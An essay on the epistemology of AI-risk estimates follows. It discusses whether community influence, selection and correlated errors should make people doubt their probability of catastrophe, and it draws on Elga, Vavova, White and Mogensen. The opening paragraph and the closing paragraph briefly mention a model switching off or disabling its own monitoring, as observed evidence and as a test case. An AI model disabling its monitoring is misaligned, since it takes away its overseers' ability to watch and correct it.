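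The second premise is true, but it can mislead. White (2010), in *You just believe that because*, points out that the cause of a belief can also be a good reason for it. In his example, he believes his friend Tom's baby is a boy because he remembers that the baby's name is Owen. An engineer might likewise raise her estimate because she joined a laboratory and watched a model switch off its own monitoring. If she had gone to work at a bank, her estimate would be lower, but only because she would have missed that evidence. If shared evidence explains the network's estimates, both premises can be true of its members and the conclusion still doesn't follow. Cohen couldn't defend his belief this way, because Harvard's students had seen all the evidence he had.

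If a member was already worried when she joined, her worry didn't come from which community she happened to join, but a similar argument applies to whatever made her worried in the first place. *Lucky to be rational* (Elga 2008) describes twins, Jill and Jack, who learn that their parents tossed a coin when they were infants. The coin decided which twin got a treatment that makes arguments for God's existence seem more persuasive and which got the opposite treatment. Jill believes in God and Jack doesn't. Neither got their view from a congregation, yet chance explains their views at least as much as it explains Cohen's.

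A readiness to accept strange conclusions could be just as accidental. So could a person's reading. Marius, the founder of Apollo, received a copy of *Superintelligence* in his first week at university. If we change the first premise to "if you had been born with a different temperament" or "if someone had given you a different book", it may be true of people who were worried long before they joined. It may also be true of a sceptic who went into machine learning because she liked building things and had never cared for speculation.

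Almost every belief has some accident in its history, so the premises can't be enough by themselves. We need a way to tell which accidents matter.

### When people should doubt their own estimates

One answer is that the cause implies nothing about whether the estimates are right. Vavova attributes to the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin the view that someone with good reasons for a belief can count it as luck that their upbringing led them to it. She replies that someone who learns he was hypnotised into believing that Portland is the capital of Maine should doubt it, because the hypnosis, though it has no bearing on geography, is evidence that he has probably made a mistake.

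Elga proposes that people should lower their confidence if the accident put them at risk of breaking their own standards of reasoning, a test that fits influence by pressure well. He compares this to hypoxia, a lack of oxygen that impairs pilots' judgement while leaving them feeling relaxed and sure of themselves. A pilot who has worked out that she has enough fuel to reach Hawaii, then notices how high she is flying, should become much less confident in her sums, even if she happened to get them all right.

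The researcher who hears 30% every day at lunch, from people who will decide on his next grant, is in much the same position. He doesn't think that lunch or grants are evidence about AI, so if they changed his estimate, he has broken his own rules without noticing. Suppose he began at 5%, now says 25%, and suspects that pressure accounts for half the change. His odds rose by a factor of 6.33. To remove half of that rise on a multiplicative scale, he divides his current odds by the square root of 6.33, or about 2.5, which leaves odds of about 1 to 7.5, or 12%. He has no reason to go all the way back to 5%, let alone to zero. A doctoral student who stopped worrying because her supervisor laughed at the subject should correct her estimate upwards by the same method.

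Influence by argument is harder to judge. Elga imagines that students at Oxford and Harvard come to adopt different basic standards of reasoning, and that each group applies its own standards perfectly. He thinks that learning of the school's influence would then give a student no special reason to doubt her conclusions. On this view, the same would be true of someone who learned in the concerned network to trust a long argument when each step looks sound, and who follows that rule carefully.

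But few newcomers meet arguments in such clean conditions. Elga also describes students who share the same standards but accept weak arguments too easily when local experts endorse them. An engineer persuaded in a reading group led by people she admires can't easily tell which kind of student she resembles. She could try the argument on someone who dislikes it, or ask herself whether she would accept an equally long chain of reasoning about a disaster that none of her friends believe in.

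Vavova's test is stricter about which arguments a person may use. In her example, half of the participants in an experiment see hidden cues that push them towards one reading of some data on pet therapy. Afterwards they all learn about the cues, but not which half they were in. A participant can't reason that because pet therapy works and she believes it does, she must have been in the half that saw no cues. She has to set aside the belief and the arguments for it, and ask whether she has good independent reason to think she is mistaken. Here she does, because there is a 50% chance that someone tampered with her judgement.

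According to Vavova, Cohen has such a reason too. He considered the two universities equally good, but they taught their students opposite things, so at least one was misleading its students, and it could easily have been his. Suppose a graduate in 2021 had offers from OpenAI and MIRI, thought them equally good places to learn about the danger, and chose the one with the shorter commute. She then learns that the median estimate was 26% at OpenAI and 70% at MIRI. By Vavova's test, she should doubt her own estimate whichever one she joined, even if only arguments changed her mind and she followed her own standards.

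She could keep her confidence if she had an independent reason to think the other office was a worse place to form a view. Vavova's example for Cohen is that Harvard's leading philosopher might have been charismatic and Oxford's boring, in which case Harvard's students would be more likely to have been swayed by a guru.

Both sides of the AI dispute have reasons of this sort. A member of the network can point out that many sceptics don't know its basic terms, which she can notice without assuming the ideas behind those terms are right. A sceptic can reply with Vavova's suggestion that a guru's influence may be stronger in small, concentrated communities like the network. Neither reason is decisive, and anyone who counts only the reasons that favour their own side is weighing the evidence unfairly.

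White and Mogensen (2016), in *Contingency Anxiety and the Epistemology of Disagreement*, hold that if learning about an accident in your past gives you reason to doubt a belief, it does so by revealing disagreement. On this view, Cohen should worry because able philosophers at Harvard reject what he accepts, and his choice of university matters only for what it reveals about them. Whether argument or pressure changed a person's estimate would then make no direct difference to whether they should doubt it. Scott Alexander, for example, has already lowered his estimate because the superforecasters disagreed with him. If he now learned that his friends had shaped his view, he would have no reason to lower it again, unless the news also made him think better of the superforecasters' judgement compared with his own.

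This test also applies to a group in which everyone agrees. Vavova describes a case of White's in which Harvard has no graduate students, but would have produced sceptics of the distinction if it had. Mogensen calls such disagreement "arbitrarily absent" and thinks it can still count against a belief. An office whose sceptics have all resigned and a computer science department that worried students avoid are both fair examples.

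Vavova accepts that disagreement is one sign of error but denies that it is the only one. If a dictator had brainwashed everybody, nobody would disagree, but anyone who found out would still have reason to doubt their beliefs. She seems right, and this matters for AI because worried people and sceptics could share a mistake that they would not discover by arguing with each other.

Trusting an estimate less can mean raising it. Suppose a sceptic at 0.1% decides there is a 20% chance that the worried side has judged the evidence correctly, in which case the correct estimate is 25%. Her new estimate should be 0.8 × 0.1% + 0.2 × 25%, or about 5%. A worried person at 25% who gives the sceptics the same 20% chance of being right should move to about 20%. The same self-doubt raises the sceptic's estimate about fiftyfold but lowers the worried person's by only a fifth. But the sceptic needs a reason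 to give the worried side as much as a 20% chance of being right. Otherwise any group could greatly raise her estimate just by announcing an alarming number.

### Whom a group's average leaves out

An outsider, by contrast, may have no estimate of her own to defend. She wants to know how much the summit's 25% estimate should change her view.

If selection produced that figure, it reflects who joined the field rather than what informed people in general think. Suppose 1,000 people independently study the case for an AI catastrophe. Eight hundred conclude that the risk is 2% and go back to their jobs, while the other 200 conclude that it is 30% and go to work on AI safety. A survey of the AI safety field would find an average of 30%, although the average among everyone who studied the question is 7.6%. So even independent estimates can mislead an outsider who hears only from the people who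 joined the field.

The remedy is to survey the whole pool. For the network, that would include everyone who applied to a fellowship, finished a course or read the main books for a university class, even those who now work at banks. Weighting current members' answers can't replace this unless we know how much more likely worried people were to join, and nobody has measured that.

Selection also makes a group's answer less informative because we could have guessed it. *A Bayesian Solution to Hallsson's Puzzle* makes this point about people whose wishes drive their reasoning. We can roughly predict what they will say, so hearing it should not change our minds, however able they are. The same applies to guests whom organisers invite partly for their outlook. Unexpected answers are more informative, such as a MIRI researcher putting the risk at 1%, or Geoffrey Hinton deciding late in a famous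 career that the danger was near.

Machine learning researchers are also a self-selected group, since worried people may avoid the profession or leave it. Few of them have thought hard about the question, so their median estimate combines some informed opinions with many quick ones. The right survey would cover people who know the arguments, whatever they went on to do.

Superforecasters have an advantage here because they didn't earn that title for their views on AI. But they volunteered for a tournament about extinction, and some worried forecasters may already have changed careers. The medians from the later collaboration need a much larger correction because the organisers chose both sides partly for their estimates. Those medians therefore show almost nothing about forecasters or safety researchers in general.

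### How many independent opinions a group contains

If influence produced the summit's figure, the 59 answers are not independent, so averaging them won't cancel the mistakes that respondents share. Averaging largely cancels unrelated mistakes because some people guess too high and others too low.

Let *n* be the number of people, σ² the variance of each person's error, and *r* the average correlation between any two people's errors. The variance of the group's average error is

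σ² × (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) / *n*.

With *m* fully independent people it would be σ² / *m*. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent opinions that would be as informative as the group:

*m* = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*).

For 59 people and *r* = 0.3, *m* is 59 / 18.4, or about 3.2. The value 0.3 is an illustrative assumption, because nobody can measure *r* here without knowing the correct estimate. Adding more people from the same group barely raises *m*, which can never exceed 1/*r*. With 590 attendees instead of 59, *m* would be about 3.3.

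The wide spread of answers at the summit doesn't rule out a large shared error. If something in the network's culture raised everybody's estimate by ten points, the answers would be just as far apart. Suppose members' individual errors have a standard deviation of 25 points. If their errors were independent, the average of 59 answers would typically be off by about 3 points. But a correlation of 0.3 implies a shared error of about 16 points on top of the individual ones, and the average would typically be off by about 17.

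Arguments can produce shared errors, just as pressure can. If one essay convinced all 59 people and it contains a mistake, they have all made that mistake. Selection can also produce shared errors, by gathering people whose temperament biases them in the same direction. An outsider may therefore need to correct for both influence and selection in the same group.

The table applies the formula to the summit, the superforecasters in the 2022 tournament and the machine learning researchers in the December 2024 survey.

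| Group | People | Independent opinions if *r* = 0.05 | If *r* = 0.1 | If *r* = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summit attendees | 59 | 15.1 | 8.7 | 3.2 |
| Superforecasters | 89 | 16.5 | 9.1 | 3.2 |
| Machine learning researchers | 1,489 | 19.7 | 9.9 | 3.3 |

If opinions are equally correlated within each group, the researchers' far greater numbers give them almost no advantage. Critics who say that the network's members copy one another should therefore be careful about citing a thousand researchers who disagree, since those researchers may have got a common impression from the same teachers and conferences.

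The correlation probably does differ. It may well be lower among the researchers than at the summit, because the researchers work on several continents and many have never met. The superforecasters gave their final answers after team discussions, so their first forecasts, which they made alone, are likely more independent than the medians people usually quote.

These assumptions affect what an outsider should conclude, though less than one might expect. The researchers' figure is 10% and the summit's is 25%, in answer to different questions. If we ignore that difference, an average that counts every person equally is about 11%. Weighting each group by its number of independent opinions gives 17% if *r* is 0.3 in both groups, and 12% if it is 0.3 at the summit and 0.05 among the researchers. None of these is the right answer, because the calculation assumes that the two groups are equally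 knowledgeable and that neither is biased in a known direction. *The Epistemology of Disagreement* argues for modelling such cases in full, with separate allowances for how expert each person is and how much they depend on one another. Doing that for AI risk would first require finding out who learned what from whom.

An easier improvement is to collect opinions before people discuss them. This reduces the number of answers that just repeat someone else's, but it doesn't remove errors that people share because they read the same book.

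### Whether this leads to doubting everything

One objection is that if an accidental history were enough to undermine a belief, hardly any belief would be justified. People's views on politics, religion and medicine also depend on where they grew up and whom they met, and so do philosophers' views about irrelevant influences.

A student might reason that at most one university's standards can be right, and that she had at least a 50% chance of learning the wrong ones. She has no independent reason to think she was lucky, so she concludes that she can't reasonably be confident that she was. Elga traces the worry to this last step. But the student also has no independent reason to think that human reasoning works at all, and by the same step she would have to doubt that too. He argues that any good answer to this general scepticism will also answer the worry about universities.

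Vavova thinks Elga and White too readily excuse people from doubting their beliefs, because they consider only a very demanding rule, under which you must doubt a belief unless you can independently show that you are reliable. Her own rule requires doubt only when you have independent evidence that you are unreliable. The experimenter in the pet therapy study knows only that someone might conceivably have tampered with her mind, which is true of everyone. The participants know there was a 50% chance that their minds were tampered with. Under Vavova's rule, they should doubt their conclusion about pet therapy, but the experimenter doesn't have to doubt hers.

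This distinction matters for AI because nobody can show that they are reliable about a catastrophe that has never happened. Under the demanding rule, both worried people and sceptics would have to give up whatever confidence they have. Vavova's rule requires specific evidence, such as that one researcher's estimate rose each time he changed offices, or that another's fell when he received company stock. Most people on both sides have never looked for such evidence about themselves.

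A more practical reply is that outsiders can examine the arguments directly. An outsider who learns that one essay persuaded all 59 summit attendees can read it instead of working out how many independent opinions the group represents. Whether its reasoning is good doesn't depend on how many people it persuaded or whether they found it through friends, and learning where a belief came from can't show that it is false.

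The strength of this reply depends on what there is to examine. Hypoxia would also affect a pilot checking her sums at the same altitude, so she would do better to radio them to someone on the ground. Similarly, a member of the network who rereads the arguments with the same habits of thought, among the same people, may find them convincing for the same reasons as before. A sceptic who rereads them in a department where everyone finds them silly is no better placed to judge them.

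A worried researcher and a sceptic can settle some of the questions without relying on either person's judgement. For example, they can run the same test on a model and see whether it disables its monitoring. They can't yet test systems far more capable than any that exist, so to get from today's results to an estimate for 2100 they have to decide how much a theoretical argument should count. Their temperament and their colleagues can still affect that decision, even if they agree on every experiment.
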